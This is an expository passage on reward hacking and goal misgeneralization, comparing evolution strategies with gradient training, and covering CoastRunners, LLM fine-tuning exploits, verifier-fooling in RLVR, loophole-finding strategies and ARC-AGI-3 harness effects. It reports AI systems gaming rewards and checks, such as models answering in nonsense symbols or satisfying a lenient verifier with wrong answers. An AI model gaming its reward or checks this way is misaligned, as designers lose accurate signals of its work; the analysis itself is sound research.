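### Changing the game and inspecting the network

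Changing the game can separate some of these explanations. Suppose that the corridor has a limit of ten steps, so the agent can reach the exit only by leaving at once, and that the agent's inputs include the positions and values of the prizes. Three networks that behave identically in training may then differ in tests:

| Network | Original corridor | Exit moved ten steps to the left | Exit worth only 2 points |
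|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps right | Leaves | Misses the exit | Leaves |
| Heads for the exit | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Plans for the most points | Leaves | Leaves | Circles the coin |

Moving the exit shows whether an agent is acting from habit, but only changing the points distinguishes an agent that seeks the exit from one that seeks points. Even this test can mislead, because an agent that plans for points would also leave if its weights still contained the old value of 20.

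The test has to use levels where the rival goals lead to different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these levels "distinguishing". In its version of keys and chests, most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests are not distinguishing, because an agent that values keys for their own sake still ends up opening chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for useless keys. These counts are only a rough guide, since the layout and whether the agent can reach everything also matter.

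An agent that fails a changed test may have the wrong goal or may be unable to cope with the change. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by testing whether its path looks more like that of an agent heading for some square or that of an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, one policy went to where the goal used to be, and its path was several million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the alternative. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and the method gave it only a 7 per cent chance of being an agent. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and it describes the policy's behaviour, not the algorithm that produces it.

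Researchers have to inspect the network to find the algorithm, and they can easily look at the wrong part. The *CoinRun* agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. *Reward Function Design* explains that agents of this kind generally judge complex plans by the learned estimate, which can differ from the true reward in new situations. The *CoinRun* critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop there, but it kept running to the right all 114 times it reached the wall.

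The same danger arises with Batali and Grundy's evolved networks. In one design, the agents inherited all their behaviour and chose whichever action their network gave the highest "predicted reinforcement". These predictions never correlated positively with fitness, yet the agents did better than those of the other two non-learning designs in nearly every comparison. The researchers had named the predictions for what they built the network to calculate, but evolution produced values that only ranked good actions highest.

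## Is evolution more or less prone to exploits than gradient-based training?

One of the best-known exploits in a video game came from reinforcement learning rather than evolution. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI's researchers had included the game in a racing benchmark because they assumed that the score would reflect finishing the course.

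DeepMind (2020) treats the targets in *CoastRunners* as a shaping reward, meaning extra points along the way that make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward assigns a number to every position and, ignoring discounting, gives the agent the change in that number at each step. If the number is the distance along the track, a boat gains points by going forward and loses the same points by going back, so it gains nothing from a full circle. The *CoastRunners* targets instead gave the boat points again on every lap.

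Circling scores more than finishing the course, so a genetic algorithm that ranked boats by score would also select a circling boat if it found one. But training methods could differ in how easily they find an exploit and whether they keep it.

### The argument from neighbouring networks

Evolution may be less prone to exploits because an evolution strategy (ES) optimises a smoothed objective, which is the average score of many mutated copies of a network rather than the score of the network itself. Suppose an exploit scores 1,000 points but works in only 1 per cent of the mutated copies, and the rest score nothing. It adds 10 points to the average, while intended play that scores 100 points and survives in 90 per cent of copies adds 90. Selection on each network's own score would favour the exploit, but the ES objective favours intended play. For the exploit to match intended play, it would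 have to work in 9 per cent of copies or score 9,000 points.

An exploit that needs precise timing could plausibly survive mutation in as few as 1 per cent of copies. If it depends on 20 separate weights, and a mutation leaves each one usable 80 per cent of the time, all 20 remain usable in about 1 per cent of copies.

The protection depends on σ, the size of the mutations. Suppose the exploit works only while one weight stays within a narrow band, and the weight stays there in 1 per cent of copies when σ = 0.1. When σ = 0.001, it stays there in 79 per cent of copies, so the exploit contributes 790 points, while honest play contributes at most 100.

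*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains how an ES differs from ordinary slope-following. A finite-difference method changes the weights very slightly to estimate the slope of the score at one point, whereas an ES with a large enough σ also moves towards regions where changes to the weights do little harm. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) summarises the test of this on networks with nearly 167,000 weights, in which networks from the ES withstood random changes to their weights better than networks from a method that optimised a single network.

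This is evidence of robustness to changes in the weights, not of resistance to exploits. Lehman and colleagues leave open how much such robustness matters. They also note that a large σ makes the ES less suitable if the route to the best policy narrows as the score rises. The preference for robust policies can therefore rule out good policies that need precise weights. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the advantages they claim fade in high-dimensional problems.

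### Exploits that survive mutation

The argument also assumes that exploits are more fragile than honest play. In the corridor game it can be the other way round. To circle the coin, the network has to choose correctly on only two squares, the starting square and the coin's. To reach the exit, it has to choose correctly on ten. Suppose that a mutation spoils the choice on each square with a probability of 5 per cent, and that a spoiled policy scores nothing. Then circling survives in 90 per cent of copies and leaving in 60 per cent. With a limit of 30 steps, the two policies compare like this:

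| Policy | Own score | Copies that survive | Average over copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 20 | 60% | 12.0 |
| Circle the coin | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |

Leaving has the highest game score, as the designer wanted, but circling has the highest average. Smoothing can therefore favour an exploit that the score itself does not. Simple, repetitive exploits are the most likely to benefit, and the wall-climbing wiggle in NERO, which evolved consistently, may have been one of them.

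The amount of protection also depends on the evolutionary algorithm. If an algorithm averages raw scores, an exploit worth almost a million points, like the platform bug in *Q\*bert*, would win even if it worked in only 1 per cent of copies. The Salimans algorithm replaces scores with ranks, which removes the advantage of such a huge score. The ES that found the bug also uses ranks, but it updates the network from only the best 50 of 798 copies. An exploit that works in 1 per cent of copies would work in about eight of the 798, and those eight would take the top places and supply 44 per cent of the update under the algorithm's recombination weights. A genetic algorithm that carries its best network over unchanged, as Such and colleagues' does, can keep a fragile exploit indefinitely because that copy never has to survive a mutation.

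In the main comparison by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, one of three long *Q\*bert* runs with this truncated ES found the platform bug, and none of the three with the Salimans algorithm did. The argument predicts a difference in this direction, but three runs of each are too few to confirm it. The bug does show that evolution strategies can find exploits, including one that fails in most episodes. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also relate these results to a question that Lehman, Chen and colleagues left open, whether networks that tolerate changes to their weights also tolerate changes in the game. On some games, even the best evolved networks did not cope with different starting conditions. However, Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not test the effect of changing these networks' weights, so the networks could still have tolerated such changes.

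Some exploits are common before training begins. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained language models against a program that checked their answers but accepted some wrong ones. It used GRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to the same question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make answers with above-average rewards more likely. At the start, the checker accepted 69.5 per cent of answers, but only 30.5 per cent were correct. After training on 320 sampled answers, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent, but 2.2 per cent were correct. All five runs changed in the same direction.

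The experiment did not include an evolution strategy. But if more than a third of a model's answers already fool the checker, the exploit probably doesn't depend on precise weight values. Many mutated copies would use it too, so averaging over them would offer little protection.

### Training a language model to give short answers

Qiu and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion weights, to answer questions more briefly. The reward depended on how short an answer was, not directly on whether it was right, so it could obviously be exploited.

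They trained the model with GRPO and with an ES. For GRPO, they could subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, equal to β times the KL divergence between the two models' answers. The ES had no such penalty. With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced a model that answered in nonsense symbols instead of words. It did not do so with larger penalties, and the ES never did. The table gives means ± standard deviations across four runs of 1,000 iterations:

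| Method | Reward | KL from the original model | Nonsense answers in some runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

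The ES earned at least as much reward as GRPO without a penalty, and its results varied much less between runs. With the smaller σ, its answers also stayed closer to the original model's.

However, the first two rows leave out the models that hacked the reward, so their means describe only the GRPO runs that did not. The table does not give the number of excluded models, and Qiu and colleagues say only that hacking happened "sometimes". They also kept only settings with an average reward above 0.85. The ES rows cover eight runs. If each run had a 30 per cent chance of ending in nonsense, all eight would still avoid it about 6 per cent of the time. The comparison covers only one model, one reward and one conspicuous kind of exploit. A short wrong answer in ordinary words would also earn the reward without giving the designer what they wanted.

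The February 2026 version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still reports this experiment, and the abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference still lists "reduced susceptibility to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. The paper's impact statement calls ES inherently less susceptible to it than gradient-based methods and cites the earlier work by Lehman, Chen and colleagues in support, although that work concerned changes to the weights.

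Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that the networks neighbouring a hacked model usually aren't good. The other is that the methods explore differently. GRPO makes a random choice at every token (a word or part of a word), so it has many chances to produce a nonsense symbol. If a symbol has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing at each token, about 2 per cent of 200-token answers will contain it, and GRPO can reinforce it if those answers earn more reward. In their ES, each mutated copy always picks its most probable token, so a nonsense symbol appears only if a mutation makes that symbol the most probable.

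Only some of these explanations would apply to a genetic algorithm that mutated the weights and played deterministically. It would share the advantage in exploration, but it would not average over neighbours. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that mutating the weights smooths out a jagged reward, but acknowledge that they still need direct evidence for this.

It is uncertain whether any smoothing remains in so large a model. Sarkar and colleagues' theorem shows that smoothing disappears if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights. For seven billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and Qiu and colleagues used values of σ roughly a hundred times larger. Their search may therefore still favour robust regions, but the theorem describes a limit and doesn't establish what happens at any particular σ.

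### Forgetting and drift

An ES can avoid nonsense answers and still damage a model in ways that the reward does not measure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' ES implementation to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. During training, they also tested the model on HellaSwag, a benchmark of abilities it already had. The ES nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable.

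After 500 iterations, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times further from their starting values than GRPO had. GRPO left about 95 per cent of the weights almost unchanged, whereas ES changed most of them. Abdi and colleagues tested forgetting with one model and one older task, and did not test for reward hacking.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain the drift as mostly a random walk. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in turn. At each iteration, an ES moves every weight by α times an average of N random numbers, weighted by scores rescaled to have a variance of 1. If a weight has no effect on the score, the average is pure noise with a variance of 1/N, so each iteration adds about α²/N to the expected square of that weight's displacement. Over d weights and T iterations, the total distance D is given by

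D² ≈ α²dT/N.

Hoy and colleagues trained a model with about four billion weights, using α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 iterations per task. With these values, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. They measured 87.28 and 173.00 for the ES model, compared with only 1.00 and 1.84 for the GRPO models. Nearly all of the ES model's movement can therefore be explained without reference to the reward.

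This movement doesn't raise the score, so it isn't an exploit, but a designer who watches only the score can't see what it damages. After the four tasks, the ES model had lost 3.7 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the GRPO model had gained 0.8. The ES model didn't get worse at everything, however. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it gained 2.2 points while the GRPO model lost 1.3.

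The low KL in the short-answer experiment does not always occur in other experiments either. Hoy and colleagues also found a slightly lower KL for ES than for GRPO on the first task after training on it, 0.21 against 0.38 nats. But when they later trained the models on mathematics, the ES model's answers to chemistry questions shifted by 0.62 nats and the GRPO model's by 0.01. Across three random seeds, the average shift on other tasks was 53 per cent of the shift on the trained task for ES and 23 per cent for GRPO, though the ES figure varied widely.

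A result from Hoy and colleagues fits the picture of an ES settling in broad regions. When they moved the original model's weights in the direction GRPO had found, accuracy rose within a very short distance and then fell quickly, whereas it rose gradually over a much longer distance in the direction the ES had found. Yet models partway between the two solutions also performed well, so no region of poor models separated them. These tasks rewarded correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a hacked solution would be equally easy to reach from an honest one.

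Stopping ES training early limits forgetting. With 300 iterations per task instead of 100, the model did better on each task when trained on it alone, but when trained on the tasks in sequence, it forgot much more of what it had learned on earlier ones. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, too, much of the forgetting happened after the Countdown score had stopped improving.

### Evolving strategies instead of weights

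Evolutionary search can also look for exploits without changing a model's weights. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated sets of rules with loopholes and rewarded a language model for the outcomes of its strategies. In one, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply, and the loophole is to buy a ticket to somewhere further on and get off at the stopover. The Historical rules are real ones with later corrections removed. The Synthetic rules contain planted loopholes, and the Fictional rules have the same loopholes in invented worlds.

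They compared a relative of GRPO with EvoPrompt, which keeps a population of texts and asks a language model to combine and mutate them. A third method, best-of-n, simply drew all its strategies from the untrained model. All three could try the same number of strategies. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found:

| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
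| Best-of-n | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| EvoPrompt | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real (Historical) rules, but EvoPrompt matched it on the Synthetic rules and beat it on the Fictional ones. On the Historical rules, a language-model judge rated the feasibility of EvoPrompt's strategies at 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.80 for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues think that some of EvoPrompt's apparently severe loopholes relied on invented details.

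So evolutionary search does not by itself avoid exploits. But EvoPrompt selects texts rather than averaging over networks with slightly different weights, so these results are not evidence for or against the argument about neighbouring networks. Best-of-n found slightly more loopholes than EvoPrompt on two of the three sets, which suggests that many loopholes were easy to find without evolution.

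### Which comparisons are fair?

A fair test would give both methods the same reward, the same starting model and the same amount of computation, and would then count exploits. The Atari results don't come close, because the methods often differed in reward clipping and in the number of frames played. The three experiments that fine-tuned language models with both methods come closer:

| Experiment | Task reward | Starting model | Amount of training | Tested for exploits? |
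|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Same, but some GRPO runs add a KL penalty | Same | Same number of iterations | Yes |
| Countdown and forgetting | Same | Same | Same batch size and number of sampled answers | No |
| Four tasks in turn | Same | Same | Tuned separately for each method | No |

Only the first is directly about exploits, and its fairest comparison is between the ES and GRPO with β = 0. The two methods may use different amounts of computation for the same number of iterations, because the ES runs mutated models without backpropagation, while GRPO also calculates gradients.

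The quality of the GRPO implementation also matters. On Countdown with the small model Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO scored at most 14.9 per cent against the ES's 16.8 in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, but 37.6 against 15.2 in Abdi and colleagues'. Abdi and colleagues suggest that the implementation, the settings or the way of testing may account for the difference. Any of these could also change how often GRPO produces nonsense. The short-answer result is therefore a reason to expect fewer exploits from this ES in similar fine-tuning, but not yet from evolution in general.

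## Does success at simple games tell us about general intelligence?

Designers use a game score as a proxy for the play they want, and people who read the results may then treat it as a proxy for the player's intelligence. Inferring intelligence from the score is fairly safe for human players, because someone with a checkers rating of 2046 must have learned the game using abilities that also work elsewhere. Blondie24 earned the same rating with a network that can only evaluate checkers positions.

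### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Under this definition, no level of play at a single game demonstrates intelligence, because a designer can produce the skill by building in knowledge or supplying more training data.

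His example is little more than a lookup table. It stores a good action for each situation it has met, and in a new situation it uses the action for the most similar stored one. With unlimited practice, it could play any video game well. OpenAI's 2019 *Dota 2* program trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its release to the public, weaker players found reliable ways to beat it.

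Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. For an evolved player, the evolutionary search is the learning system and the finished network is the skill program. The network's score measures skill at one game. Measuring the intelligence of the search would require knowing how much play it needs to produce good networks for a range of unfamiliar games. The search that produced Blondie24 needed 126,000 games of checkers, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 34 years.

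How much an unfamiliar game demands depends on how far its solution differs from what worked in training. Chollet's formula for this generalisation difficulty is

GD = H(S | S_train) / H(S),

where S is the shortest program that plays well in the test, S_train is the shortest program that plays as well as possible in training, and H(S) is the length of S. H(S | S_train) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when S_train is available as input. If S is 1,000 bits long and 50 bits are enough to build it from S_train, the difficulty is 0.05. If the training solution is no help, it is close to 1. No algorithm can calculate H exactly in general, so the formula is more useful as a definition than as a practical test.

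Chollet suggests turning existing games into tests of learning. An arbiter secretly designs several variants of a game with new rules, not just new levels. An agent trained on the original then has to learn the variants, and its score is the amount of experience it needs to reach a set standard.

### What a set of games can represent

A high score across many games shows ability at those games, but not necessarily general intelligence. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to claims that benchmarks measure general ability, mainly for tests of image recognition and language. People choose a finite set of tasks for each benchmark, and the choice reflects particular data and purposes, so calling the set "general" does not make it represent all other tasks.

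The same objection applies to Atari games. They vary a good deal, but they were all sold for a single console, and nobody sampled them from the tasks an intelligent system might face. Chollet adds that developers know the games in advance and can prepare their systems for each one. Wilson and colleagues report that a single program evolved by Kelly and Heywood could play three Atari games with little loss of performance. That is broader than playing one game, but the program had evolved on all three, so the result does not show how it would cope with a fourth.

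In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Ullman and colleagues proposed a different test that keeps the game and changes the goal. A person who can play *Frostbite* can also try to get the lowest possible score, finish as close to 100 points as possible without going over, or touch every ice floe exactly once. The person needs little or no new practice, because knowing how the floes and the igloo work helps with all these goals.

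Such and colleagues used random search to find a network that plays *Frostbite*. Its only input is the screen, so it would keep building igloos even if the goal changed. This is partly a limit of its design, which gives it no way to receive instructions. But if the search had to start again from random weights for every new goal, that would also show that the search had kept nothing reusable from the first.

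### Easier games that trained agents fail

In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) modified Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. They trained agents with PPO, a gradient-based method, for 10 million frames and tested them on both the original and the modified game. They also trained new agents on the modified games, and had at least three people per game practise on the original and then play both versions. The table shows mean scores for five of the modifications.

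| Game and change | Agent, original | Same agent, changed | New agent trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
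| Pong, opponent stands still after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |

When *Pong* is changed so that the computer opponent stops moving, the agent misses the ball, which reveals a shortcut. In the original game, the opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the agent can judge the ball's height by watching that paddle. A common method for inspecting such networks highlights the parts of the screen that influence their choices. Here it highlights the ball and both paddles, which gives the false impression that the agent follows the ball.

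But the people also lost at *Pong*. On the changed game, the agent no longer had an advantage over them and scored about the same. In *Boxing*, it still beat them with one arm.

The *Kangaroo* result has another explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and can earn points on the way by punching monkeys. When the monkeys were removed, people walked to the joey. The trained agents scored nothing, but so did new agents trained on the easier game from the start. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the original agents had never been rewarded for reaching the joey. Removing the monkeys took away the danger, which made the game easier for people who understood its aim, but it also took away the frequent points that the agents needed in order to learn. *Ms. Pac-Man* is clearer evidence of failed transfer, because a new agent learned the changed maze about as well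 as the old one had learned the original.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a larger study, with 32 variations of 17 games. Most of their agents had trained for 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play. They measured the change in an agent's score relative to random play:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

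where M is the agent's score on the original game, R is the score for random play, and M′ and R′ are the same scores on the changed game. For example, if random play earns 10 points in both versions and the agent drops from 110 to 60, the change is −50 per cent. At −100 per cent, the agent is no better than random.

About 130 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the changed version for 15 minutes each. Their scores rose with the change on 13 of the 15 games. The scores of all the pixel-based agents fell sharply on most of the games, and even the most robust agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its score on ten. When the researchers coloured the player's paddle and the ball red in *Breakout*, the PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4. Agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels coped well with new colours but usually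 not with changes to the gameplay.

The results also depend on exactly how the game is changed. In *Freeway*, Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars, which should make crossing the road trivial. Four of the six pixel-based agents then averaged less than one crossing, PPO managed about eight, and IMPALA did slightly better than in normal traffic. In another version, which stopped the cars at the edge, PPO rose from 31 crossings to 39 while IMPALA fell from 33 to 11. Testing on only one variation would have given the wrong idea of how adaptable either agent was.

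The people and the agents were also not tested under quite the same conditions, because the agents' weights were frozen, whereas the people could keep learning during their 15 minutes of playing the changed game. In Chollet's terms, the study compares skill programs with learning systems. Letting the agents train for the same 15 minutes would test their ability to learn, although the extra 54,000 frames would probably not help them much after 200 million. Blüml and colleagues say in a footnote that by "intelligence" they mean only the ability to adapt to simplified versions of a task, which is much narrower than their title suggests.

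None of the agents in the two studies was evolved, so the studies do not show how evolved players would do, but there is reason to expect similar failures. The evolved *Kung-Fu Master* program chooses its punch mainly from the average value of one colour channel, so recolouring the screen could well break it. However, the early *Centipede* program presses the same buttons on every frame and would pass any test that changed only the colours, so passing such a test doesn't demonstrate intelligence either.

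### Could richer environments produce general abilities?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that, without the right built-in assumptions and tests, "reward alone is not enough" to produce agents that understand their tasks. They are responding to Silver and colleagues' hypothesis that reward is enough. Silver and colleagues give the example of a robot whose only goal is to keep a kitchen clean. To do this very well, it would need to recognise dirty dishes, remember where things go, handle them without breaking them, understand what people say about dinner, and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues argue that maximising one simple reward in a sufficiently complex environment could require most of the abilities that people call intelligence.

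The Atari failures do not refute this argument. In ordinary *Pong*, an agent can earn nearly the maximum score by watching the opponent's paddle, so training on reward does not favour learning anything more general. A defender of the hypothesis would expect this result from such a simple environment and predict better results from a richer one. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because its defenders can attribute any failure to an environment that was too simple or a learner that was too weak, and Silver and colleagues do not specify how much complexity or training would be enough.

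Jeff Clune, who helped develop the genetic algorithm for Atari, suggests that evolution could create the richer environments. In *AI-GAs* (2019), short for AI-generating algorithms, he proposes using a search to design the network's architecture, its learning method and the tasks it learns from. He points out that evolution on Earth has produced general intelligence once, starting from very simple organisms. He does not claim to know how much computation it would take to repeat this.

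POET (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) is a small working example of the third part. It pairs two-legged simulated walkers with obstacle courses:

1. An evolution strategy trains each walker on its own course.
2. The program mutates the courses, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps, and keeps new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
3. It regularly tries walkers on each other's courses, and a walker that does better than the current one takes its place.

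Some of the resulting walkers crossed courses that the same evolution strategy could not solve by training on them directly. A skill learned on one course sometimes helped with another. But the mutations could produce only a few kinds of obstacle, so the walkers got better at crossing rough ground and had no chance to learn anything else.

Chollet proposes something similar, a "teacher" program that keeps creating tasks at the limit of its students' ability, and compares it to POET. He thinks the teacher would need an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, because a fixed generator limits how varied its tasks can be. He also observes that human bodies evolved in a limited range of environments but can swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest. Selection can therefore produce abilities far broader than the tasks that shaped them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any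 environment people have built is rich enough for this to happen.

### ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper introduced ARC, a benchmark that tests how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle uses coloured grids and has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning method could make meaningful progress on it. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, had scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of ARC and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

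The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for each level is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1,

so a player that takes 20 actions where the human standard is 10 gets only a quarter of the marks. At launch, people could solve all the games, while the best language model scored 0.37 per cent.

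In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness keeps only the notes that the model chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

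| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Provider Adapter made a large difference at every level of effort, so the choice of harness can make progress look bigger than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. Sol reached 38.3 per cent when OpenAI used similar settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still gave the same two scores for Astra.

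Letting a model keep its own reasoning is reasonable, as a person would keep theirs. But when a programmer writes a harness for a particular game, part of the skill is the programmer's. At the March launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Chollet would exclude such harnesses but allow general settings that any customer can use.

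Astra also learned the games with little play. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. Astra's results are much better evidence of general learning ability than a high score in *Pong*, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof of general intelligence.

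The benchmark counts only actions within the game, not the experience a model gained in training or the computation it does between moves. Chollet's definition requires comparisons to account for prior knowledge and experience, so a low action count is only part of the efficiency he describes. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC results, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

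Developers can also optimise for a benchmark. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format was public, and the model scored 30.2 per cent on the benchmark, nearly four times the previous record. It improved much less over Opus 4.8 on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way. The private set's author thinks these results fit training on similar puzzles, though he can't tell what data Anthropic used.

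*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a puzzle test may mainly measure aptitude for puzzles, even if a system hasn't been trained for it. Such a test may also fail to show whether learning lasts. *Continual-ARC* (2026) points out that ARC tests learning within a single episode, not whether a system retains the skill or can use it to learn a related one faster.

### Inferring ability from a score

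A high score on a familiar game is good evidence of skill at that game under the test conditions, but not of the ability to learn another game. A low score does not show a lack of general intelligence either. In the HackAtari study, people lost at *Pong* by almost 14 points on average, while an agent beat the same opponent by 16, yet the people could learn far more kinds of task than the agent could.

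When an agent fails on an easier version of its game that a new agent can learn, as in *Ms. Pac-Man*, the failure suggests that the first agent relied on details of the original game. This is a limitation of the trained policy, and the same training method might produce a more adaptable one if the maze changed during training.

Quick success at many unfamiliar games that the developers could not prepare for supports a broader conclusion, but only about similar games. Researchers could test evolutionary search in this way by changing a game's rules and continuing from the evolved population. If this population needed 2,000 episodes to play well again, while a population with random weights needed 15,000, the first round of evolution would have produced something reusable. If both needed 15,000, the original high score would have reflected only skill at the old game.

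## What do small games teach about specifying rewards?

When researchers catch an agent exploiting its score, they usually change the fitness function, the test or the game and run the search again. Their accounts help anyone who has to write a reward, because they record which changes worked, which ones later generations got around, and what drawbacks each one had. It is less clear how much a failure in a small simulated world reveals about a system that can read, plan and act outside a game.

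### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks. Evolution shaped both the body and the network of simple computing units that drove its joints. Sims wanted the creatures to find ways of moving over land, so he measured their average ground speed over a simulated life of ten seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and that some somersaulted to keep moving.

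Falling over scored well because a rigid tower that topples about its foot moves its centre sideways by half its height. A 6-metre tower covers 3 metres this way, the same distance as a creature that shuffles along at 0.3 metres per second for the full ten seconds. A mutation that makes the tower slightly taller also raises its score slightly, whereas legs don't help until several parts work together.

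Sims still measured speed but changed the test. Before each measurement, the program switched off the creature's muscles and the ground's friction and let the body sink until its centre of mass was as low as it would go, so height gave no advantage. He took a similar precaution in a later contest, in which two creatures competed for a cube. Each started behind a sloping plane, so a taller creature had to start further back and could not win just by falling onto the cube.

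For swimming, Sims measured the furthest distance from the starting point, so that circling earned nothing extra, and gave more weight to speed near the end of the test, so that one good push at the start was not enough. Some swimmers still exploited the physics simulator, which moved everything forward in short time steps and made small errors when parts moved fast. They twitched small body parts so quickly that the errors propelled them through the water. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their own corners together, triggering a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air. Sims patched both faults. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, offers a video that includes outtakes of such cheating.

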